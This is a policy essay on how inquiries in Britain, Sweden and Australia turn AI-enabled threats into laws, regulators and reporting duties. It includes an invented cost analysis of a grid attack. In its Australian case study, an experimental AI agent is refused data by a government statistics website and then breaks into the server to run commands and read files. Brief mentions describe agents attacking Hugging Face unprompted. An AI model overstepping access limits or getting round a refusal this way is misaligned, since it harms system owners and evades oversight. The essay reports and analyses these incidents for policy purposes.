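LBC reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited the speed and nature of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as signs that the hackers had used AI tools. He gave no technical details, which was right while investigators were still working, but nobody outside the government can check his conclusion. An inquiry should aim to make its own conclusions easier to check.

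First, the inquiry's staff should privately tell the software's maker and the affected hospitals about the weakness, and agree on a repair date with them. The report can then name the type of weakness, its likely consequences and who has to act. It should leave out the product's name, the order of the steps and the engineers' instructions to the AI model. For example, it could include this sentence: "In our tests, an AI agent took control of a hospital network from one ordinary computer, because the same password opened several systems." Hospital managers can act on that, and criminals learn little from it because reused passwords are a very old weakness.

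Details that are harmless on their own can be dangerous when combined. For example, a table of the hospitals the inquiry visited, a supplier's name in a witness statement and the date of a repair might be enough to identify the targets. Before publication, the inquiry should give the draft and all its published evidence to security specialists who did not work on it, and ask them to try to reconstruct the attack with the help of a current AI model. If they succeed, the inquiry should remove more detail.

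The full version can go to a parliamentary committee with security clearance, so that at least some people outside the inquiry can check the reasoning. The inquiry can also publish many of the technical details after the hospitals have fixed the weakness. But a method for making a virus more dangerous should stay secret permanently, because the human body can't be updated like software. For biology, the report could state how many steps a model helped with and how far an independent biologist agreed, without naming the steps.

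Companies will ask for cuts too, sometimes more to avoid embarrassment than to protect security. The terms that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, agreed for its four-month assessment inside OpenAI deal with this quite well. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions (thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

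A public inquiry should explain any cuts to its published report but keep the final decision on them, subject to the courts and any legal power that ministers have to restrict publication. Beside each cut, it could print who asked for it, even if that meant naming one company 200 times. It could also give the general reason for the cut and say whether the conclusion would look weaker or stronger with the missing evidence.

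## Turning a rated threat into a policy measure

Suppose an inquiry rates an AI-enabled attack on the power grid at 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact. A minister can see from these scores that the threat is serious, but not whether to buy spare transformers, change the law or contact the US government. To get from the scores to a decision, the inquiry has to work through nine steps.

| Link | What the inquiry has to establish | What goes wrong without it |
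|---|---|---|
| Rated threat | How likely and how severe the scenario is | A vivid but minor threat takes the money |
| Path to harm | Each step from the attacker's first move to the damage | The measure blocks a step that attackers can avoid |
| Existing safeguards | Which laws, equipment and staff already interrupt the path, and whether they work | The government relies on a plan that nobody can find |
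| Gap | Which steps nothing reliably stops | A new law repeats an old one |
| Possible measures | Several different ways to close the gap | The first idea wins |
| Comparison | What each measure would save and cost | An expensive measure crowds out a better cheap one |
| Responsible body | Who must act, with what powers and money | Each agency waits for another |
| Deadline | When the measure must be working | Officials can call it "ongoing" for years |
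| Test of success | What result would show that the harm is now less likely or less severe | The government counts activity instead of safety |

A policy can sound complete even when several parts are missing. Narayan (2026), the British AI minister, set out the government's plans in a speech on 12 October 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He called a major cyberattack on the country "likely, if not inevitable", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The government would consider stronger legal protections and how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an attack.

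In the table's terms, the government had a threat and some possible measures, but nobody had to act by a particular date. The same month, it filled part of this gap by proposing a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before parliament. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

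Narayan could also cite two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. That is useful work, but the number is little evidence of safety unless someone knows how many vulnerabilities remain and which of them matter. A thousand minor flaws may be less dangerous than one password that gives access to the whole network. A better test would be to hire specialists to break into the same systems before and after the repairs, and compare how long it took them.

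### Kinds of measure

Measures can serve four purposes. On the power grid, separating the control system from the office network helps *prevent* an intrusion. Monitoring the network at night helps *detect* one. Cutting off an infected substation is a way to *respond*, and spare transformers help the grid operator *recover*. Governments should usually want some of each, because a country that spends all its money on prevention will have no other measures in place when prevention fails.

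A government can reach the same result through different instruments. For example, it could pass a law requiring grid companies to keep spare transformers, or buy some itself. The table gives one example for each instrument and shows whether a country without frontier developers could use it.

| Instrument | Example for the grid | Job | Open to a country without frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
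| Law | Let a minister order a data centre to disconnect an AI agent that is attacking the grid | Respond | Yes, for data centres on its own territory |
| Regulator's powers | Let the energy regulator test companies' networks without warning | Prevent | Yes for networks; for foreign models, only if the developer cooperates or wants the market |
| Spending | Buy spare transformers | Recover | Yes |
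| Standards | Ban shared passwords between office and control systems | Prevent | Yes |
| Order to an agency | Tell the cyber security agency to monitor grid networks at night | Detect | Yes, and often within weeks |
| International agreement | Have developers' home governments pass on warnings about escaped agents | Detect | Yes, if those governments agree |

Such a country can therefore do most of what would protect its grid, though it has little power over the model itself. It can write a law that claims authority over a foreign developer, as the British clause does, but if the developer ignores an order, the government may have little to threaten it with except loss of market access. That threat would not deter a criminal who has already downloaded an open-weight model.

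The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has concluded that no single approach is enough. It wants specific laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The list is sensible, but Britain could enact the first four measures on its own and would need other countries for the convention. An inquiry should avoid recommending that the domestic measures be delayed until the convention is agreed.

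### Working through an attack on the grid

This example, including its figures, is invented. An attacker uses an AI agent to steal the password of a contractor who services substations for a regional electricity company. The agent uses the contractor's account to enter the company's office network, where it finds a computer that also connects to the control system. The agent opens the circuit breakers at 60 substations, then wipes the control room's computers so that nobody can close the breakers remotely. Two million people lose power for four days in January while engineers drive from substation to substation.

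Most of this has a precedent. In December 2015, attackers remotely opened breakers at substations in western Ukraine, without using AI, and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within hours, largely because they could still go to the substations and close the breakers by hand.

The inquiry would next compare the path with the company's safeguards. Employees need a code from a phone as well as a password, but contractors need only a password. The company logs unusual activity, but nobody reads the log until morning. It keeps its backups on the same network that the agent wiped. It removed many of its manual switches years ago to save money, and the engineers who knew how to restart the grid without computers have retired.

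Requiring contractors to use a phone code is so cheap that the company should do it without waiting for a report. That leaves three larger gaps, and a possible measure for each:

- **Monitoring.** Staff and an AI model watch the network day and night. This costs £15 million over two years and stops half of the attacks before any breaker opens.
- **Restart.** The company reinstalls manual switches, buys spare parts and holds regular drills. This costs £20 million and shortens the blackout from four days to three. It also avoids an expected £19 million of losses from storms and equipment failures.
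- **Rebuild.** The company builds a new control system with no connection to the office network, which stops 80 per cent of attacks. The two-year share of its cost is £60 million.

A blackout costs £1 billion a day, so the attack would cost £4 billion. If it has a 2 per cent chance of happening within two years, the expected loss is £80 million. Monitoring would avoid half of that, or £40 million. It would cost £15 million, leaving a net benefit of £25 million.

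Restart avoids £20 million, a quarter of the expected loss, plus the £19 million from storms and failures, and its net benefit is £19 million. Rebuild avoids £64 million but costs £60 million, so its net benefit is only £4 million. On these figures, the inquiry would recommend monitoring.

However, nobody can know that the chance is 2 per cent, so the next table repeats the calculation with chances of 0.2 per cent and 20 per cent.

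| Measure | Net benefit at 0.2% | Net benefit at 2% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | −£11 million | £25 million | £385 million |
| Restart | £1 million | £19 million | £199 million |
| Rebuild | −£54 million | £4 million | £580 million |

Each measure is the best in one column. Restart has the highest net benefit if the likelihood is below 1.4 per cent, monitoring between 1.4 and 3.75 per cent, and rebuild above that. A single British likelihood band, 1 to 5 per cent, overlaps all three ranges, so experts could agree on the score and still not know which measure to choose.

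Restart is the only measure that pays for itself in every column. Even if no AI agent ever affected the grid, the measure would lose only £1 million, because the company would use the switches and spare parts after storms. A minister could approve it this year without deciding which experts were right about AI, which is a good reason to prefer it to monitoring, even though monitoring looks £6 million better at the central estimate.

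Monitoring also depends on an AI model that a foreign supplier might withdraw, a weakness the table doesn't show. *AI-driven Cyber Threats*, a report by the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA), warns against building critical defences around a service that the organisation cannot control, replace or do without. It cites Anthropic's suspension of access to two advanced models in 2026 after a US government directive. If the grid company had no usable model for a quarter of the time, and monitoring was correspondingly less effective, its net benefit at the central estimate would fall to £15 million, less than that of restart.

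If an attack has a 20 per cent chance of happening, however, choosing restart over rebuild gives up £381 million. Anyone who thinks the three likelihoods are equally plausible should choose rebuild, because the likelihoods average 7.4 per cent. The figures also leave out deaths. Four days without heating in January would kill people, so the inquiry should print its estimate of deaths beside the financial figures rather than include it in the total.

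The company could also buy monitoring and restart together. If restart shortened the blackouts that monitoring failed to prevent, the pair would have a net benefit of £34 million at the central estimate and £484 million at the high one. At the low estimate it would lose £11 million, the same as monitoring alone. If the government can afford £35 million, the pair looks like the best choice for now. The government could also pay for the design of a new control system and agree on a test result that would start construction, such as an open-weight model breaking into a replica of the company's network. Waiting for the result before starting the design would add months or years to an already slow project.

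The last three links turn this choice into a recommendation. The one for restart could read: "By 1 December 2027, the energy regulator should require every electricity distribution company to show that it can restore supply within three days without its control-room computers." The regulator would choose some substations at random, without warning, and time the engineers. If they were too slow, the measure would have failed, even if the company had bought many switches.

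### The British human rights committee's gap analysis

Parliament's human rights committee examined whether British law protects people's rights from AI. Its September 2026 report is one of the fullest gap analyses of the subject. A gap analysis compares risks with the laws, powers and capacities that already deal with them. The committee held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions.

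The Joint Committee on Human Rights arranged its analysis by the stages of an AI system's life: before use, during use, and after it has caused harm. This arrangement reveals the main gap, which is that British law applies mostly once an organisation puts a system to use, so responsibility falls on the hospital or employer that bought it rather than the developer that designed it. The committee also found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers. A hospital could therefore be liable for a fault that only the developer could have found.

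Regulators cannot test an AI system before release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statutory power and depends on developers' cooperation, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). After release, people often don't know that AI helped make a decision about them. If an employer relies on faulty AI software to discipline someone, that person may never learn that they had grounds to challenge the decision.

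The report has 59 numbered findings, 20 of them recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). The committee's central proposal is an AI bill that sets heavier duties for riskier systems. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and everyone in the supply chain would have to take reasonable steps, according to their role, to prevent harm. Organisations would have to tell people when using AI in ways that could significantly affect them. The bill would set out broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update than an act of parliament.

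A single independent body would oversee all this. It would write the codes, monitor harms, take complaints and punish companies that broke the rules.

Most of these measures fit the gaps. The power to approve a system before release addresses the finding that regulators cannot block one, and duties on developers address the finding that the law covers only their customers. The committee's most drastic recommendation is harder to turn into a workable measure. It would ban the development and supply of very powerful AI systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including systems that could evade human control. Someone would have to decide which systems those are before they exist, and the committee left the precise list of prohibitions to a public consultation. A British ban on development would also miss most of the systems it targets, because American and Chinese companies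 build most frontier models abroad.

The bill would also do little to protect the power grid, because an attacker who uses an open-weight model from abroad doesn't need British approval. An inquiry into national threats therefore could not simply adopt the committee's list, though this gap isn't a fault in a report on human rights.

The government had two months to reply, but three days after the 14 November deadline it still hadn't published a response. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports that the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has accused the government of lacking urgency and taking a wait-and-see approach. He has some grounds for complaint, because the government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models.

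Prime Minister Andy Burnham's announcement of 30 November overlaps with the report but doesn't respond to it. He called for international agreement that people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong, that developers should report risks and incidents, and that independent experts should check their work. 10 Downing Street calls the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact", and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives 27–28 November 2027 as the date of the summit meant to adopt it. Whether Burnham meets that deadline depends partly on other governments, and his plan doesn't settle whether Britain will have an AI bill or a new regulator.

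### One regulator or several

On 4 February 2026, the committee heard from three bodies that already regulate parts of AI: Ofcom, the communications regulator; the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law; and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. According to Computer Weekly, they favoured a body to coordinate them over a single "super-regulator". The Information Commissioner's Office also told the committee that AI's problems for privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", as quoted in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Regulators have an interest in keeping their powers, but they also know their fields.

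That knowledge is the best argument against a single regulator. In *AI & Human Rights*, an analysis for the law firm Brabners, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn that one body might impose the same rules on everyone and fail to understand how different industries use AI. Someone who can judge whether a chatbot gives reliable legal advice may not know what happens when software misreads the load on a transformer. Ludlam and her colleagues also point out that a new act cannot deal with the immediate risks because it would take time to write and put into effect. Recruiting the regulator's staff would take longer still.

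Committee member Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines. Medicines also do great good and great harm, and raise questions of privacy and human rights, but no developed country would do without a dedicated medicines regulator. The comparison works best for testing before release. But a medicine usually has a limited set of approved uses, while the same AI model may write hospital discharge letters and help run electricity substations.

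A coordinating body would not close the gap that the committee found, because Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the equality commission have no power to approve or refuse a new AI product, and meeting regularly would not give them that power. Parliament could give it to each regulator separately, but then the health, energy and financial regulators would all have to test the same model.

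It would make more sense for one body to examine general-purpose models before release and for existing regulators to deal with how hospitals, banks and power companies use them. The business committee's proposal is close to this. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could order independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or stop a release. AISI would supply the technical evidence. There would still be disputes about the boundary, for instance over a general model that a company has adapted to control substations, so the act would need to name who decides such cases.

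The government has resisted creating a single regulator in a related field, cyber security. In the debate on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers 12 infrastructure sectors, Lord Birt proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience with a wider remit. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government rejected the idea, at least for now. Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI. Amending a bill already in parliament would be much faster than passing a new one, but it would give AISI enforcement work that the business committee wants to keep separate. A cyber security law is also an odd place for rules on discrimination.

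### Sweden's direct route

Sweden has acted on one AI threat without waiting for a new law. In June 2026, the Swedish engineering academy (IVA) published a short report on what the country should do about AI-driven cyberattacks in the next 12 months. Nine specialists from universities, the telecoms company Ericsson, security firms and elsewhere worked on it from May to June.

The group collected statements from reports by foreign agencies, AI developers and others rather than attempting new research, and asked experts to agree, disagree or abstain. It adopted statements with broad support as its own position and treated the rest more cautiously. This is a quick way to find out what specialists already agree on, and an inquiry could do the same in its first month. However, the method is less likely to identify a threat that the existing reports have missed.

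IVA recommended five priorities:

- **Speed:** shorten the time between learning of a weakness and acting on it, partly by settling beforehand who can make which decisions.
- **Basic security:** install updates, control who has access, keep backups and practise for incidents.
- **Governance:** have boards and public-sector leaders identify the services that must keep running, and the suppliers those services depend on.
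- **Cooperation:** share warnings between companies and public bodies in normal times, not only in a crisis.
- **Defensive AI:** use AI to find flaws and monitor networks, under human control.

The academy's advice is sound, but it did not assign each task to an agency or estimate costs, and its only timetable was the coming year. The academy called the report interim and promised more detail later in 2026. It also treated AI mainly as a tool that makes attackers more productive, rather than as an independent actor. A month later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, so the longer report should probably give more attention to attacks that nobody ordered.

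The Swedish government's orders supply some of the missing steps between a rated threat and a policy measure. On 9 July, the government told its signals intelligence agency, Försvarets radioanstalt (FRA), to coordinate national work against AI-driven cyber threats. The order, *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026), also made the agency's National Cyber Security Centre the official contact point for companies that build advanced AI models. The centre had until 13 November to report orally to the government and propose next steps within its expected budget.

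On 3 September, the government told FRA to start a pilot with the armed forces' support. Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt och Försvarsmakten att analysera och påbörja utvecklingen* (2026) suggests the agency could use AI to look for vulnerabilities and test the defences of public authorities and essential services. FRA had to present a design by 30 October and must deliver a written final report by 29 January 2027. The government wants a model that could later support many organisations, and cites Cyber Shield, a British plan to use partly or fully autonomous AI in national cyber defence.

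Neither order mentions the academy's report, so it is unclear whether the report led to them. The September order refers to the national cyber security strategy, the July order and work in other countries. The July order came within weeks of the report, and three people from the National Cyber Security Centre had taken part in the academy's discussions. But the academy and the government may have been responding to the same developments, with help from some of the same people.

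Any country with a competent cyber security agency can issue orders like these. They took effect without a vote in parliament, and they name who must act and by when. In Britain, by contrast, a recommendation to create a regulator needs a government bill before anyone can start hiring.

The speed has drawbacks. Neither order gives FRA a new power to make a private electricity company accept its help or fix the problems FRA finds, and neither could make a foreign developer hand over a model. The July order asked for an oral report, which leaves outsiders little to check. Both tasks must also fit within existing or planned budgets, so FRA may have to take staff off other work.

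Recovery gets little attention too. Sweden's strategy aims to strengthen the country's ability to prevent, detect, handle and recover from cyber threats, but the July order mentions only the first three, and the suggested pilot is mainly about prevention. If the invented grid figures are roughly realistic, the government may be neglecting the measures that are easiest to justify when nobody knows how likely an attack is.

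The orders also lack a test of success. In the September order, the government asks for "concrete operational benefit" without defining it, so FRA could scan 50 organisations and call the pilot useful even if none of them fixed anything. The government could instead ask what share of the serious weaknesses the organisations fixed within 30 days, and whether a second AI-assisted attack on the same networks took longer or failed.

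## How Australia went from an AI incident to proposed law in 2026

Australia went from an AI incident to a proposed law in less than five months. Unlike Sweden, it had to explain an intrusion into its own government's servers, and it used both a parliamentary committee and a review by officials to decide what to do. The government had promised AI legislation before it knew about the incident, so the case helps show how much difference an inquiry makes.

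### How the government found out

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent was an experimental model for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures.

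When the website refused it some information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor, and the portal was an old system separate from Medicare itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

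The prime minister's office heard about the intrusion 92 days after it happened. In November, the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show when each part of the delay occurred. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Stage | Dates | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI |
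| From that record to an email to the Australian government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 | The government |

OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It may have found it slightly before 12 August, the date by which its security team had documented the incident. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Some checking was necessary, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

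The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning in an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and began work on the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and reported it that day to the national cyber security centre. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the prime minister's office learned of it four days later.

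Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public the following week. He complained about OpenAI's delay and its choice of a public inbox, and both complaints were fair. But the government then took nine days to pass the news to its own AI institute, a delay that no duty on OpenAI would have prevented.

The emails also seem inconsistent with what ministers first said. Marles had described the agent's contact with three other websites, including that of the Institute of Health and Welfare, as apparently normal use of public information. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute. Officials should want to know about a failed attempt even though it does no damage, because the agent's next attempt succeeded.

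### The parliamentary committee

Both houses of parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, eight days after OpenAI documented the intrusion and three weeks before OpenAI told Australia. The incident therefore did not influence the committee's mandate, which covered 13 areas, including national security, productivity, living standards, copyright and whether existing laws were adequate. Written submissions were due by 14 September, according to Webb and colleagues, so almost nobody who met the deadline could have written about the Medicare portal.

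The members came from both houses and included government, opposition and independent politicians. Jo Briskey, a Labor member of the lower house, chaired the committee, and Jonno Duniam, a Liberal senator, was deputy chair. The committee held hearings in Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne in October. Over the whole inquiry, it heard from industry, unions, researchers and members of the public, among others, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

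Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, was probably the most useful witness for the later law. He apologised again for the incident and described new monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model goes online in a way it should not. He also said that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's support made it harder for other companies to call such a rule unworkable.

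The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October, 53 days after parliament created it. It mainly advised placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents to the government. It also wanted clear deadlines for companies to report incidents, an immediate review of how agencies protect their data, and monitoring of the risk that people use AI to develop biological weapons. Companies that trained frontier models in Australia would have to give the country's signals intelligence agency early access to those models.

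The final report had come out by 24 November, with 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman, the committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. The Medicare incident is a good argument for this because OpenAI used the agent only internally, so an evaluator who tested products before release would never have seen it.

An evaluator inside OpenAI would probably not have noticed the intrusion in June either, since it was hidden among billions of runs. But they might well have heard about it in August, when the security team wrote it up, and could have told the government then. Embedding evaluators would therefore have helped more with the 29-day delay than with the 54-day one.

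Most frontier companies train their models outside Australia. The committee suggests that they could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, so Australia would not need to station its own staff in San Francisco. This arrangement would also leave Australia dependent on other governments' goodwill, as Britain was that autumn when the White House reportedly asked developers to delay British tests.

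The committee also recommended more money for the AI Safety Institute and a standing parliamentary committee on AI, which the independent MP Kate Chaney had urged in August. Many of its other recommendations concern data centres, copyright and the workplace. The independent senator David Pocock dissented on copyright, arguing that AI companies should have to ask permission before using Australian work.

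### The rapid review

Albanese had ordered a separate review when he announced the intrusion. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the review with help from other agencies, and the government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November. Officials could examine the affected server and read secret intelligence, which the committee could not easily do. However, they were reviewing a failure that was partly the government's own.

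The government accepted all 18, but this commits it to less than it seems to. Recommendation 3 asks the government to *consider* compulsory, time-limited reporting when AI systems misbehave or carry out cyberattacks. Recommendation 4 asks it to *explore* legal protection for companies that report incidents. The government could do both and still decide against a new law. EconoTimes also reports several more practical proposals:

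- train agency staff in AI
- strengthen basic cyber defences
- reduce the number of government systems that people can reach from the internet
- work out what the AI Safety Institute needs for research and testing
- check how AI could affect the hazards in national crisis plans, and report the results by the end of 2026.

The check on crisis plans has a deadline and could lead to a new assessment of AI threats, which would be valuable because Australia has no national risk assessment.

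The review's most novel idea is a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if an AI model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia's main federal hacking offence requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, so it is hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a system without its developer's staff knowing. Under the new offence, prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions instead of anyone's state of mind.

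Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials, and there the company has to prove it had adequate procedures. The published wording for AI does not settle who would have to prove what. The burden of proof matters because most of the evidence about a developer's precautions is on the developer's computers. In the Medicare case, a court might ask why an agent without full safeguards had internet access, and whether OpenAI could have introduced its new monitoring before June.

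### From the intrusion to the proposed duties

Also on 10 November, Albanese and three other ministers announced that they would legislate compulsory protections through the Australian AI Standards, a planned set of national rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia:

1. Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment.
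2. Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
3. Allow independent evaluation of the models.
4. Notify the government rapidly of incidents.
5. Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.
6. Respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with penalties, and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The British business committee wants a similar division of work.

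The next table compares the weaknesses in the Medicare case with the measures that the government, the committee or the review proposed.

| What went wrong | Proposed measure | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with reduced safeguards could attack an outside server | Security controls during development | Which controls a company must use |
| OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice | Risk management; the committee also wants active monitoring | A standard for how quickly companies must detect intrusions |
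| OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Australia | Rapid notification | A number of hours or days |
| The warning spent nine days inside the government | None of the six duties | A round-the-clock contact point with a duty to alert other agencies |
| An old public website had a serious flaw | Better basic defences and fewer exposed systems | Money and dates for the repairs |
| Nobody outside OpenAI could see the problem | Independent evaluation; the committee also wants evaluators inside companies | What evaluators may see and whom they tell |
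| Nobody knew whether OpenAI had committed a crime | A possible "failure to prevent" offence | A decision to create it |

The notification duty would have helped less than its prominence suggests. If OpenAI had been required to report the intrusion within three days of documenting it, the prime minister's office would have heard after about 66 days instead of 92. Most of the remaining delay would have come from slow detection. The law should therefore also require companies to check what their agents do online, either during the run or soon afterwards.

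Australia could deal with the fourth problem in the table tomorrow by naming an official contact for AI developers, as Sweden did in July.

The duties would also apply only to companies that operate in Australia. OpenAI does, but an agent from a company with no Australian customers could enter the same kind of website, and that company might have no duty to tell anyone.

### What the duties would do about other threats

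Several of the duties would also help against threats unrelated to the Medicare portal. Independent evaluators could test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and security controls could make it harder for spies to steal the model. A company required to manage serious risks throughout development would have to consider loss of control before release. The duty to follow new standards matters most for this threat, since nobody yet knows which safety methods will work on much more capable systems.

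The duties offer less protection from criminals who have already downloaded an open-weight model. The review's advice to repair government systems and disconnect some from the internet is more relevant to that threat, and it would also help against ordinary hackers.

The committee also considered dependence on foreign models, which none of the six duties directly addresses. It recorded evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off even close allies' access, and recommended more domestic capability, including support for adapting open-weight models. The Australian Academy of Science, which represents leading researchers, replied that the country also needs public computing infrastructure and that the committee had not explained how to pay for it. The Academy's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposes a levy of 2.5 per cent on AI companies and data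 centres. The Academy's members would benefit from the computers, but a backup model is useful only if someone in Australia can run it.

The duties also do little to address the manipulation of public information. In a speech prepared for 24 November, Foreign Minister Penny Wong warned that AI makes foreign interference faster, cheaper and harder to recognise, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge*. The committee recommended measures on labelling AI-generated content, but these may work better on careless users than on foreign agents, who can ignore them.

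The committee's recommendations on rights and livelihoods covered government decisions, workplace monitoring and consultation with workers. Regardless of these recommendations, rules requiring organisations to be open about some automated decisions were already due to start on 10 December.

### Who influenced the proposals

In 2025, the government dropped plans for a dedicated AI act. It changed direction on 15 July 2026, when Albanese promised national AI standards, a new Office of AI in his department and legislation in early 2027. Nobody in the government knew about the intrusion at that point, and parliament had not yet created the committee, so neither led to the decision to legislate.

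They may still have changed what the law would contain. The July speech focused on data centres, jobs and artists' control over their work, and Anadolu Agency's *We should not treat AI as a threat* (2026) found few specific measures in it. By November the plan included compulsory incident reports, independent evaluation and a safety regulator.

The government described these protections as "aligned with" the committee's early advice, and Piper Alderman found that each of the six duties reflected a recommendation in the October letter. This match suggests that the committee influenced the government, although ministers may have already decided what to do. UA.News reports that the government had said before the letter that its planned standards would cover frontier models.

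The government may even have influenced the committee's letter. Pocock said the prime minister's office had checked a copy before the committee sent it. An Australian Associated Press journalist saw the marked copy, on which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). If the adviser's comments affected the text, the letter would naturally resemble the policy that followed.

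The incident is the most likely reason for the emphasis on rapid reporting. It gave ministers an example that voters could understand, and OpenAI was in a weak position to object. There were other pressures too. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Albanese drew a lesson from the American midterm elections, where data centres and AI regulation had been important issues. Without the intrusion, Australia would probably still have had an AI bill in 2027, but with vaguer or weaker safety duties.

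Documents could test this guess. If a draft of the standards from before 10 September already contained a reporting duty, the incident mattered less than it appears to. If the duty first appeared in late September, the committee's letter came too late to be its source.

The committee's final report came two weeks after the November announcement, so it could not have influenced those six duties, but it can still affect the drafting. The report recommends *limited-use protections*, which the announcement did not mention. These restrict how regulators can use a company's own incident report to punish it. They would cover information that companies have to disclose, and regulators would still be free to investigate independently.

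The argument for this protection is that a company may be the only one that knows about an incident, and will hesitate to report it if the report can be used against it. But the protection might have made OpenAI's email of 10 September unusable in a penalty case against OpenAI, and prosecutors would have needed to find the same facts elsewhere. The government has agreed to explore the idea. A reasonable compromise would be to protect only companies that report on time.

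### The criticisms

Briskey and Duniam responded to Pocock's complaint by insisting that the committee was working independently, and Briskey said that members had reached consensus on the letter. Their answer is more believable because Duniam belongs to the opposition and had no obvious reason to help the prime minister. But it does not explain why an adviser to the person receiving the advice needed to see it first. Pocock also worried that the chair had had no time to consider changes. A committee can easily avoid this suspicion by publishing any government comments on a draft, or by refusing to share drafts.

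Darcie Newland, a policy officer at the Working with Women Alliance, complained that the committee used a hearing to give AI companies "free rein to advertise". In The Point's *AI Select Committee*, Newland argues that members asked about future systems and investment but ignored what people already do with AI, such as making sexual images of women from ordinary photographs, producing child abuse material, and discriminating in employment and housing.

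Newland was writing in mid-October, while hearings were still under way. The final report covers some present uses of AI, including chatbots that give mental health support. But the early letter influenced the November announcement more than the report did, and the six duties are aimed at the makers of the most advanced models. Someone who uses a cheap image generator to humiliate a former partner may not be using anything made by a frontier company. Inviting the companies was still worthwhile, because the same hearings produced OpenAI's support for compulsory reporting. It would have been better to put victims' organisations on the same day's witness list, so that executives had to respond to them.

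The government has not published the full rapid review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. That is a plausible reason to withhold details of how the agent got in. But Marles said the unpublished report made clear that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections", according to Information Age, and nobody outside the government can check whether that summary is fair. In October, officials had taken down several government websites for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. If ministers want to rely on the report's praise, they should publish at least a redacted version of the findings behind it.

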